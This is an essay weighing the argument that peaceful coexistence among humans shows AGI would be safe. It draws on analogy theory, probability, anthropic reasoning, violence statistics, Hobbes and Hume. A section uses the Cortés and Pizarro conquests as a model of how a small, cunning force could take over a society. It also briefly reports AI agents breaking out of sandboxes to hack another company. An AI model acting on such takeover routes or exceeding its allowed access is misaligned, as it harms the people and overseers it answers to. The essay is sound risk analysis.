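# Is living with human intelligence evidence that artificial general intelligence is safe?

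## What the argument from human coexistence says

The coexistence argument starts from the fact that people have always lived among other intelligent beings, namely other people. Some have been far cleverer than the rest, but they have not enslaved or exterminated everybody else. Supporters conclude that people can also expect to live safely with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do about everything a capable human can do by thinking.

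Leading researchers disagree about the conclusion. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the technology, and that the idea of AI wiping out humanity does not trouble him "at all". The comparison with people is one of several reasons for his calm.

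Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are general intelligences, and some are much more intelligent than others.
2. The more intelligent humans have not enslaved or destroyed the less intelligent ones.
3. AGI would resemble a human in whatever respects explain premise 2.
4. Therefore AGI is likely to be safe.

In this argument, "safe" refers only to what a superior AI might do to people. The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, a news report on LeCun's views, separates that danger from what people may do with AI, such as making dangerous chemicals. Someone could accept the argument's conclusion and still greatly fear what people may do with AI.

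The inference depends on premise 3, which is also the premise people are most likely to leave out. Someone who has lived for years beside a friendly dog has some reason to expect a new neighbour's dog to be friendly too. If the new animal is a wolf, the old experience may still be evidence, but how much depends on why the dog was friendly. Premise 3 is likewise a claim about causes, and people often leave such claims unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI tools to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks of AI, and found that the speakers left out about a third of their causal premises.

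### AGI and superintelligence

There is no settled test for AGI. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, counts a system as AGI if it matches or beats a human expert on basically any cognitive task, leaving physical work aside. Butterick, in *Domination*, objects that the term has no single empirical definition, whereas everybody knows what would count as landing astronauts on Mars. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines AGI as having resourcefulness and reliability comparable to "(or beyond)" those of humans. That definition would include both a system slightly beyond the average person and one beyond every person who ever lived.

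A superintelligence, at the far end of that range, is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. This term is contested too. In Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer, called superintelligence a science-fiction term. Elon Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams published *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's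 *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange and notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either AGI or superintelligence.

The vagueness matters less than the difference between the two ideas. An AGI that barely qualifies as one would have abilities within the range people already know from their colleagues and teachers. It might be strange in other ways, but its level of intelligence would not be new. No human has lived alongside a mind far above the human range, so premise 2 includes no observations of one. In the statement that Common Dreams reported, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Whatever that number could mean, the gap between a brilliant person and an ordinary one is clearly a poor comparison.

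Human coexistence therefore supports a conclusion about AGI more directly than one about superintelligence. To extend the argument to superintelligence, a supporter has to add that what holds across the gaps in intelligence between people also holds across much larger ones. Supporters may soon need to make that claim. Bengio thinks that AI systems able to do AI research could take the field from AGI to superintelligence within months.

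A large language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict human text and then train further for use. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to search the web or run programs. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, so when a thousand people use a model at the same time, a thousand instances may be running. LeCun does not expect AGI to come from large language models. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). His reassurance about future machines is therefore about systems whose design he thinks researchers still have to develop.

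### Motive, power and restraint

Supporters may give quite different reasons for believing premise 2: clever people may have no particular wish to rule others, some may wish to but be unable, or a few may have both the wish and the means but be restrained by courts, voters and competitors. People tend to mix these reasons together in conversation, but each gives premise 3 a different meaning.

In the motive version of the argument, intelligence brings no wish to dominate. LeCun argued for this version in a social media post while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", as quoted by The Decoder, and that people will design AI to resemble a brilliant staff member who does not want the boss's job. He returned to the comparison in February 2026, saying that leaders should attract people smarter than themselves and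 that graduate students really teach their professors, according to Panda (2026) in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

The power version of the argument concerns whether greater intelligence makes one party able to take control of another. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that one party is often much smarter than another without taking control of it. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh them.

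The restraint version starts from the fact that society already lives with powerful agents whose goals differ from its own. Grace takes the usual argument for an AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Most of the steps still apply, yet few people regard corporations as a threat to human existence, since other people and organised groups more or less keep them under control.

These versions allow for very different machines. LeCun has said that AI will undoubtedly surpass humans in every domain, which is consistent with the motive version, since on that version a machine of any strength is harmless if it has no wish to rule. Grace's argument about power allows for an AI with thoroughly bad intentions. In one of the futures she sketches, AI systems want power but get little of it because they own no property, cannot vote and are distrusted everywhere. The restraint version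 allows for an AI that has both bad intentions and a good deal of strength. Evidence against one version may therefore not count against the others. If an AI model turned out to seek power for itself, that would weaken the motive version, but a supporter of the power version could reply that what matters is how much power the model gained.

LeCun and Grace also draw different conclusions from the human record. LeCun concludes that people have no reason to fear extinction. Grace uses the record to show gaps in an argument for catastrophe. She argues that if greater intelligence always led to domination, the world would look different. A few good counterexamples are enough to show this. Grace does not conclude that AGI is likely to be safe, which would also require premise 3. At the end of her essay, she calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and says she does not see how anyone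 could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Some of LeCun's other reasons have nothing to do with coexistence. When agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, he blamed badly built sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such systems, and said that the agents had done exactly what people had asked of them, as Forlini reports. Even his argument about AI's motives relies only partly on human experience. He likens AI to the clever employee who leaves the boss in charge, but he also says that AI will differ from humans by lacking the drives that evolution gave them. Both claims can be true, but evidence from human life bears directly on only the first.

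### The same species as evidence for danger

People who expect AI to be dangerous also argue from human intelligence. Grace notes that introductions to the subject often begin with the claim that humanity triumphed over other species because it was more intelligent. The argument then concludes that something even more intelligent would triumph over humanity. Like the coexistence argument, it combines a claim about humans with an assumption about AI. Its assumption, usually unstated, is that AI will relate to humans as humans relate to other animals. Grace disputes the claim about humans, since she credits human success mostly to shared and accumulated knowledge.

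Bengio compares a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to the European invasion of the Americas. The Europeans had vastly superior technology and the outcome for the weaker side was catastrophic, and he thinks humanity's prospects could be equally dire. His example involves a gap in technology between groups of people, whereas premise 2 is about a gap in intelligence between individuals.

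Both camps argue from humans because, before AI, humans were the only general intelligence anyone had observed. With only one species to study, they can either compare its members with one another or compare the whole species with the animals around it. These comparisons point to opposite conclusions, and which is the better guide depends partly on how much smarter than people the AI would be. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* includes considerations on both sides. It claims that building something smarter than all humans just is giving up control over it, then immediately remarks that children have generally been smarter than their parents, so yielding to the smarter party should be fairly normal.

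A difference between two things that weakens an inference from one to the other is called a disanalogy, and critics of the coexistence argument mostly raise these:

- Speed: an AI may think and act much faster than the people who are supposed to oversee it, an objection that readers raised in the comments under Grace's essay.
- Copying: a single trained model could, by Bengio's estimate, run as hundreds of thousands of instances that work without a break, whereas a gifted person remains one person.
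- Lack of empathy: an AI may know perfectly well what people feel without being moved by it, and Bengio warns against assuming that future systems will share basic human instincts.

### The order in which to test the argument

Koçak and colleagues collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from the podcast interviews, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and looked for where opposing chains of reasoning diverged. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after the others had been settled. Claims about causes made up 40 percent of the roots, forecasts 26 percent, disputes over present facts 19 percent and disputes over values 11 percent. The material comes from one podcast, and language models did most of the sorting, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution. Still, the pattern suggests that the disagreement is mostly about premise 3, which is both a causal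 claim and a forecast. When the researchers compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, one root was whether the historical pattern of finding countermeasures in time applies to a failure that allows no second attempt.

The first question is how much the observation could prove even if it were entirely true. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that sceptics of AI risk have a weak basis for using the past to predict the future of AI. If that is right, it also counts against the argument from other species, which relies on the past too. The second question is whether humans have in fact lived safely with one another, and what kept them safe where they did. The third is how much power intelligence gives one human over others. The power version depends on the answer,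 and human data can supply at least part of it.

It is useful to consider speed, copying and empathy only after that, taking them one at a time and asking whether each removes something that kept people safe. Law, trade and rivalry are best left until last. They restrain people, who act at a certain pace, exist once each and usually care what happens to somebody, so nobody can tell whether they would restrain an AI without first knowing how far it differs on those points. The balance of power also matters. Bengio argues that bargains between people or countries work only as long as neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

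## How much weight the observation can carry

The coexistence argument is an argument from analogy. Someone who argues this way sees that a familiar thing (the source) and a less familiar one (the target) share some known features, and infers that the target also has a further feature of the source. Here the source is humanity, the target is AGI, the shared feature is general intelligence, and the inferred feature is safety.

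Plenty of hopeless arguments have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes one about swans. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect congruent lines to do so, because the likeness has nothing to do with why swans flock. Counting likenesses does not help either, because nobody knows how to count properties. Reasoning, planning and learning could be three properties that humans and AGI share, or just one. The same problem affects John Stuart Mill's proposal that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a 0.9 chance that they agree in any other.

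### Which likenesses matter

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out analogies in the 1960s as tables with one column for each thing. For the coexistence argument, such a table might look like this:

| Humans | AGI |
|---|---|
| General intelligence | General intelligence |
| All think at roughly the same speed | May think much faster than people |
| Each exists once | May run as many instances |
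| Most have empathy | May have none |
| The cleverest have not enslaved or destroyed the rest | Unknown |

Reading across the table gives the likenesses and differences. Hesse also read down each column to see how a thing's features depend on one another. She required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and she rejected an analogy once a feature essential to that link was shown to be missing from the target. For example, physicists used an analogy to fluid flow to help develop the theory of heat conduction, then discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so on Hesse's account the analogy was no longer acceptable.

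Premise 3 therefore depends on which of the upper entries in the human column explains the bottom one. If people are safe mainly because nobody thinks much faster than everybody else, or because most of them care what happens to others, the fact that AGI is also intelligent is not evidence that it is safe.

The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks Hesse was too strict in requiring a causal connection. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to this attraction, but the correlation was strong and the guess was reasonable. Bartha therefore accepts other clear connections in the source, such as statistical ones, provided that there is no critical difference in the target, meaning one that removes something the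 connection depends on. For example, the difference between wet brains and dry computer chips is critical only if wetness helps keep people peaceful.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, tests an analogy by imagining an enthusiastic advocate presenting it to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. Suppose the advocate says that clever people leave others alone because intelligence brings no wish to rule. The critic can ask how anyone knows that the reason is not empathy, or fear of the police. The advocate needs an answer because the analogy depends on a different fact about AGI under each explanation.

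Some differences make an analogy stronger. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they are better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than for life there today. The ancient planet was warmer and so less like Antarctica, but cold makes life less likely. Similarly, if greed and the love of status make people dangerous, an AI without them would be less human and also safer. LeCun expects AI to lack some human drives, which could strengthen his comparison, but he needs some reason to think that those drives are not also the ones that make people decent.

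### A calculation with three hypotheses

An analogy can make an idea worth investigating without making it probable. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets resemble the Earth, and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants too. The coexistence argument has a stronger conclusion, that AGI is *likely* to be safe, so its supporters need to consider probabilities.

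A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation gives almost no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Consider three hypotheses:

- Safe as such: general intelligence does not make its possessor a danger to others.
- Conditional danger: general intelligence is dangerous only when its possessor is far superior to others, much faster, copyable or without empathy.
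- Universal domination: any intelligence seeks domination and wins it.

The observation is that humans have coexisted peacefully, in the limited sense that the cleverest have not enslaved or destroyed the rest, which is compatible with a great deal of war and crime. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before considering the observation, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Each posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of coexistence under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.75.

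| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of coexistence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe as such | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Conditional danger | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Universal domination | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total probability of the two hypotheses on which intelligence can be dangerous falls from 0.60 to 0.49, and nearly all of that reduction comes from universal domination becoming less probable. Coexistence is 19 times more probable if intelligence is safe as such than if it always dominates, but only about 1.06 times more probable (0.95 against 0.90) than if intelligence is conditionally dangerous. If safe as such and conditional danger had both made coexistence equally probable, at 0.95, the total for danger would still have fallen to 0.51. Conditional danger is now more probable than it was at the start, because it gains part of the probability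 that universal domination loses.

The human record is thus strong evidence against universal domination, which is what Grace used it for. It is weak evidence on whether AGI would be dangerous because of its speed or lack of empathy, since people who believe in conditional danger also expect ordinary humans to get along.

The observation would carry more weight if some people thought a thousand times faster than their neighbours, or could turn themselves into an army overnight, and everyone had still lived in peace. Anyone who believed in conditional danger would find that surprising. If the probability of coexistence under that hypothesis were 0.30 instead of 0.90, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2 and the total probability of danger would fall from 0.60 to about 0.25. The weight of the observation therefore depends on how far human variation extends into the conditions that people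 worry about. It extends some way, since a few people have very little empathy and a few have ruled over millions.

The starting beliefs matter as well. If someone gives universal domination a prior of only 0.02 and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, the observation lowers their probability of danger only from 0.51 to 0.49.

The same evidence also should not be counted twice. Everybody knew that humans live among other humans long before hearing the coexistence argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evidence already in a person's background knowledge cannot raise a probability again. The priors in the example belong to an imaginary person who has forgotten everything about human society. A reader who already took human society into account when forming a view about AI should not become another eleven points more optimistic on hearing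 the argument. The argument may still help someone who had never connected human society with AI safety.

Finally, the posterior of 0.48 for conditional danger is the probability that a general claim about intelligence is true, not the probability of a catastrophe. Whether AGI would cause a catastrophe also depends on which of the dangerous conditions it would meet and what people did about them.

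### If nobody had survived to count

A sceptic can object that the calculation gives the observation too much weight. If humans had destroyed one another, nobody would be alive to observe it, so any observer will find that total destruction has not happened, whichever hypothesis is true. On this view, the three probabilities of coexistence should all be close to 1, and the observation is worthless as evidence.

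The best-known version of this worry concerns natural disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) consider a volcanic eruption so large that it might end humanity. Let P be the chance that such an eruption occurs in a certain period, and Q the chance that humans survive it. Among the histories that leave survivors, the proportion with an eruption is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. Survivors who took this proportion as the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. The anthropic shadow is the range of possible disasters that no observer could find in the past.

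Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He compares the problem to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish learns nothing about small ones, because the net could not have caught them. But if she knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas argues that long survival is like the second case. Survivors could not have found a fatal eruption in their past, but the fact that anyone has survived so long is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

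Thomas then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth many generations later, and Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no eruptions. Only Jill could have looked at Earth and found it dead. Otherwise, they know the same facts about Earth's history. If Jill can use Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, Thomas sees no reason why Jack should not.

The factor of 5.5 disappears for a similar reason. Suppose Jack finds that eruptions occurred in one period out of eleven. Given that none of them was fatal, this frequency suggests a true chance of about one half. But the long run without a fatal eruption already suggested a chance near zero. The two effects cancel, so Jack should settle on about one in eleven, the frequency he observed. In Thomas's view, *Anthropic Shadow* neglects the evidence from long survival.

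Thomas's case seems the stronger one, though he acknowledges that it depends on a disputed question. In these examples, chance events affect how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about how someone should reason about chances in that situation. The coexistence argument depends less on the answer than an argument about volcanoes does, because only one of the outcomes that premise 2 excludes, a conflict that killed everybody, would leave no observers. Slaves could observe that they were slaves, and if the clever had exterminated everyone else, the clever would still be here and might find the graves.

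Smaller disasters are still informative because people survive to count them. In a second model by Ćirković and colleagues, each disaster has an unknown chance of killing everyone. Suppose observers find two disasters in their past. If each had a 0.9 chance of being fatal, the probability of surviving both was 0.01. If each had a 0.1 chance, it was 0.81. Each disaster that people survive therefore makes it less likely that disasters of that kind are usually fatal. Human history has plenty of coups, conquests and tyrannies that left witnesses. If greater intelligence reliably led to domination, historians should find the most intelligent people in charge of villages, companies and kingdoms nearly everywhere.

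It is harder to know how much we can learn about large cases from small ones. Scientists who study asteroid impacts can extrapolate from small craters to large ones, but Ćirković and colleagues note that it is unclear where the extrapolation should begin. The small and large events must also have the same causes. For example, a coup that collapses because the officers refuse their orders is little guide to one that needs no officers.

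More fundamentally, past survival is weaker evidence about a new risk than about a constant one. In Thomas's examples, the chance of an eruption is the same in every generation, so a long safe record is good evidence about the next generation. AGI would be new, and Thomas himself says that people have little to go on when a catastrophe would come from a hypothetical technology.

### Billions of people, one species

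Impact researchers can also study craters on other bodies in the solar system, while people who study general intelligence have only Earth to look at. The billions of people who have lived together are a large sample of only one species, with one basic brain design.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they survey many pupils from a single school. If n is the number of pupils and r is the share of all variation that lies between schools, the survey gives only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) pupils chosen independently from the whole country. For very large n, this number approaches 1/r. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the variation in how minds treat others lay between different designs of mind. Eight billion humans would then give as much information about minds in general as two minds picked at random from all possible designs. Nobody knows the true share, and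 if it were tiny, the human sample would be excellent.

One case can sometimes support a general conclusion. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample can generalise to the whole substance, because pure samples of it do not differ in melting point. The coexistence argument would be equally strong if general intelligence always produced the same attitude to others. But this is close to what its supporters are trying to establish, so they cannot assume it.

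Humans may not be representative of intelligence in general. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are neither fully general nor the end point among possible minds. He borrows LeCun's example of a device that scrambles the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve. The scrambled signal would contain the same information, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. Yampolskiy also defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable, which makes it equivalent to superintelligence. Few people use the term so strictly, but the point about human specialisation does not depend on that definition.

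LeCun has said that human intelligence is "nowhere near general". If so, premise 1 of the coexistence argument needs rewording, and the human record is evidence about only one specialised kind of mind. His claim that AI will not want to dominate then has to rest mostly on how engineers will design it. An AI that learned largely from human writing might resemble humans more closely than one that learned another way, but that would also need separate evidence.

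### Choosing the comparison to suit the conclusion

Advocates of an analogy naturally point to the likenesses and critics to the differences, but people have even more freedom in choosing what to compare. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who openly side with those worried about AI, quote a sceptic's remark that fearing AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A critic replied that people are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. The first comparison makes the problem look remote and the second makes the preparations look careless, but neither is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

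A safer procedure is to state the supposed cause before choosing cases, and then to include every case where that cause is present. If the claim is that greater intelligence gives control over others, the relevant cases include professors and their deans, clever children and their parents, and humans and chimpanzees. The professors support the coexistence argument, while the chimpanzees support a more pessimistic view. Anyone who leaves out either case needs a reason other than the conclusion it supports.

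Several signs suggest that somebody is misusing an analogy:

- The arguer lists likenesses but cannot name the one that produced the result in the familiar case.
- The likenesses are superficial. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A chatbot's friendly manner resembles a colleague's, but the colleague also depends on other people for wages, company and protection.
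- The arguer passes over a difference that affects the supposed cause, or makes much of one that does not.
- The conclusion is too strong. Bartha describes analogies as a way to decide which conjectures are worth exploring, and Franklin ended his list with a call for an experiment. Having "zero concerns" about extinction requires a good deal more than that.
- The arguer goes on relying on the comparison when direct evidence about the new thing has become available.

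An analogy can show none of these signs and still mislead. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, remarks that the false analogies in logic textbooks look obviously false only because readers already know the answer. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that behaved like those of mountains on Earth, and correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. The Moon also has depressions that resemble the Earth's seas, but they contain no water. Both comparisons were between the same two bodies and had a plausible cause. Astronomers had to learn more about the Moon to find out which was right.

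## How safely humans have lived with one another, and why

Premise 2 of the coexistence argument needs checking, even though it can seem obvious because most people in peaceful countries go through life without anybody trying to kill or enslave them. The reasons humans are safe with one another also need checking, since premise 3 assumes that AGI would resemble a human in exactly those respects.

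### The record of violence

Homicide is rare. It killed about 5.1 in every 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. At the 2024 rate, a person's chance of dying this way over 70 years is about 1 in 280.

The homicide rate varies widely by region. Latin America and the Caribbean had 19.3 victims per 100,000 people, while Eastern and South-Eastern Asia had 0.9. People in the first region are unlikely to want to harm their neighbours twenty times as much as people in the second. The UN Statistics Division notes in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* that organised crime and gangs affect Latin America more than any other region. Peace among humans therefore seems to depend a good deal on circumstances as well as on what human minds are like.

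Deaths from wars and massacres are harder to count. Uppsala University's annual survey of armed conflict, *UCDP* (2026), recorded around 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, or about three per 100,000 people worldwide. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of them. Only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 was deadlier. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which also uses UCDP data, gives a total of more than 255,000 for 2025.

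Another 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an armed group, up from 14,200 a year earlier. Most of the increase came from Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. The United Nations documented only 37,163 civilian deaths in all conflicts that year, less than half of Uppsala's number for one-sided violence alone, so all of these totals are best read as estimates.

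Over a longer period, mass killing appears to have killed many more people than murder. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that more than 84 million civilians had died in genocide and other mass killings since 1900, while about 36 million combatants had died in wars. UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) estimated 458,000 homicides in 2021. Even if there had been that many every year from 1900 to 2014, when the world's population was usually much smaller, the total would be about 52 million.

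Other estimates are higher. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments intentionally killed about 169 million unarmed people from 1900 to 1986, including those who died in deliberate famines. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, he later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958–62 and 50 million in colonies. Barbara Harff, who studies genocide, objects that Rummel nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses, and points out that few killers count their victims accurately. Even the lowest estimate is terrible, and the estimates differ by a factor of three, partly because they define mass killing differently.

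Harff thinks a government's power makes mass killing possible but does not cause it, so she finds Rummel's conclusion that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely" too simple. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka sent out military squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and supporters in 1989–90. Mass killings are more likely when a regime faces an armed challenge, has just seized power or follows an ideology that excludes part of the population.

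None of this directly contradicts premise 2, because nobody has shown that the killers were more intelligent than their victims. In Cambodia, where more than a million people out of about seven million died under the Khmer Rouge, the regime singled out teachers and other educated people. Supporters may have in mind a broader claim, that humans who gain great power over others will leave them in peace. The record does contradict that claim, because although some have done so, others have killed millions.

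Complete extermination is much rarer. Butcher and colleagues identified 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an organised force killed members of a political, ethnic or religious group to destroy or intimidate the group. They think most perpetrators wanted to expel people or frighten them into submission, and they note that even the Nazis failed to destroy a whole people. Some indigenous peoples in settler societies may have been completely destroyed.

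### Two conquests by very small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, looked for cases in which a small group had overthrown a large society. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, he argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. The force needs better technology and more cunning than its enemies, but the advantage need not be overwhelming.

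In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way to the capital he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily. Cortés then took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him.

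Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own soon landed to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. By July 1520 the people of the capital had risen against the Spaniards, who killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering revolt, and from there Cortés raised a general uprising while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. After winning, the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

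Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, after a civil war and an epidemic had weakened it. Pizarro promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and held him for months, giving orders through him. He later murdered the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who eventually escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. By 1572 Spanish control was complete.

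Some readers of the essay replied that disease explains these victories better than cunning does, citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*, two popular histories that give epidemics a leading role in the European conquest. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. He also cited a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, his enemies sometimes had more cannons, and no plague helped him.

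This answers only part of the objection. Cortés seized a ruler without the help of smallpox, but he took the city after the epidemic. In Peru the epidemic came before Pizarro. Afonso needed no epidemic, but he wanted ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Kokotajlo himself suggests disease may have helped the Spaniards dominate their former allies. The cases are better evidence of what a small force can do in a society already in chaos than in a stable one.

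Another difficulty is that Cortés relied on local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about one soldier in a hundred was Spanish, or even fewer, so one could equally say that the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects overthrew them with Spanish help. Kokotajlo sees this as part of the lesson, since Cortés won largely by diplomacy. But the evidence for Cortés's brilliance comes partly from Spaniards who had reason to flatter themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that their letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and make the local people seem childlike. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, later read several histories and reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

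The conquistadors were not a more intelligent species, and Kokotajlo attributes their cunning mostly to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The conquests are therefore evidence about what people do with an advantage, whatever its source. They also weaken the reassuring assumption that nobody can take over a society without first becoming stronger than everybody else in it. Cortés never became that strong, and needed only to be the best organised party among several that distrusted one another.

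But Cortés also needed tens of thousands of people to fight for him. If the Tlaxcalans had refused, his expedition would probably have ended in 1520. One reader asked why such takeovers are not more common today, and suggested that powerful countries would punish them and that the gains would seldom be worth the risk. Both suggestions explain peace by the consequences for an aggressor, as philosophers had done long before.

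### Hobbes and Hume on strength

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nature has made people nearly equal. One person may be stronger or quicker than another, but the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". Even the strongest person has to sleep and eat, and cannot fight off a whole village.

Hobbes thought that people were even more equal in mind than in strength, except in science, by which he meant skill in reasoning from general rules. This exception did little to weaken his argument, because few people in his day had much of that skill and it gave them little power over their neighbours. The exception is harder to set aside when applying his argument to AI, because a superior machine would presumably excel at science.

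Equality alone does not bring peace. Hobbes thought that people of equal ability would have equal hopes of getting what they wanted, and so would fight whenever two of them wanted the same thing. Peace requires a common power that can punish anyone. Without one, as Hobbes put it, there is no law, and without law there is no injustice. Equality gives everybody a reason to accept such a power, because nobody is strong enough to be safe without it. A person who could never come to harm would have no such reason.

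His solution is also dangerous, because a government strong enough to keep citizens from murdering one another is strong enough to murder them. Estimates of mass killing suggest that organised killers took more lives than private ones in the twentieth century. The safest societies have usually had a common power that courts, voters or rivals could restrain.

David Hume considered what would happen without equality. In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but that justice would not apply to them. They would keep their possessions only as long as people let them, and human kindness would be their only protection.

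Hume argued that people follow rules of justice because everyone gains from them. If the weaker side can never cause trouble, the stronger side gains nothing by respecting its property. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume described this relationship in social terms, such as command and obedience, but refused to call it a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

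Hume also had a real case in mind. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Hume did not think that the native Americans really were such creatures, but the Europeans behaved as if they were.

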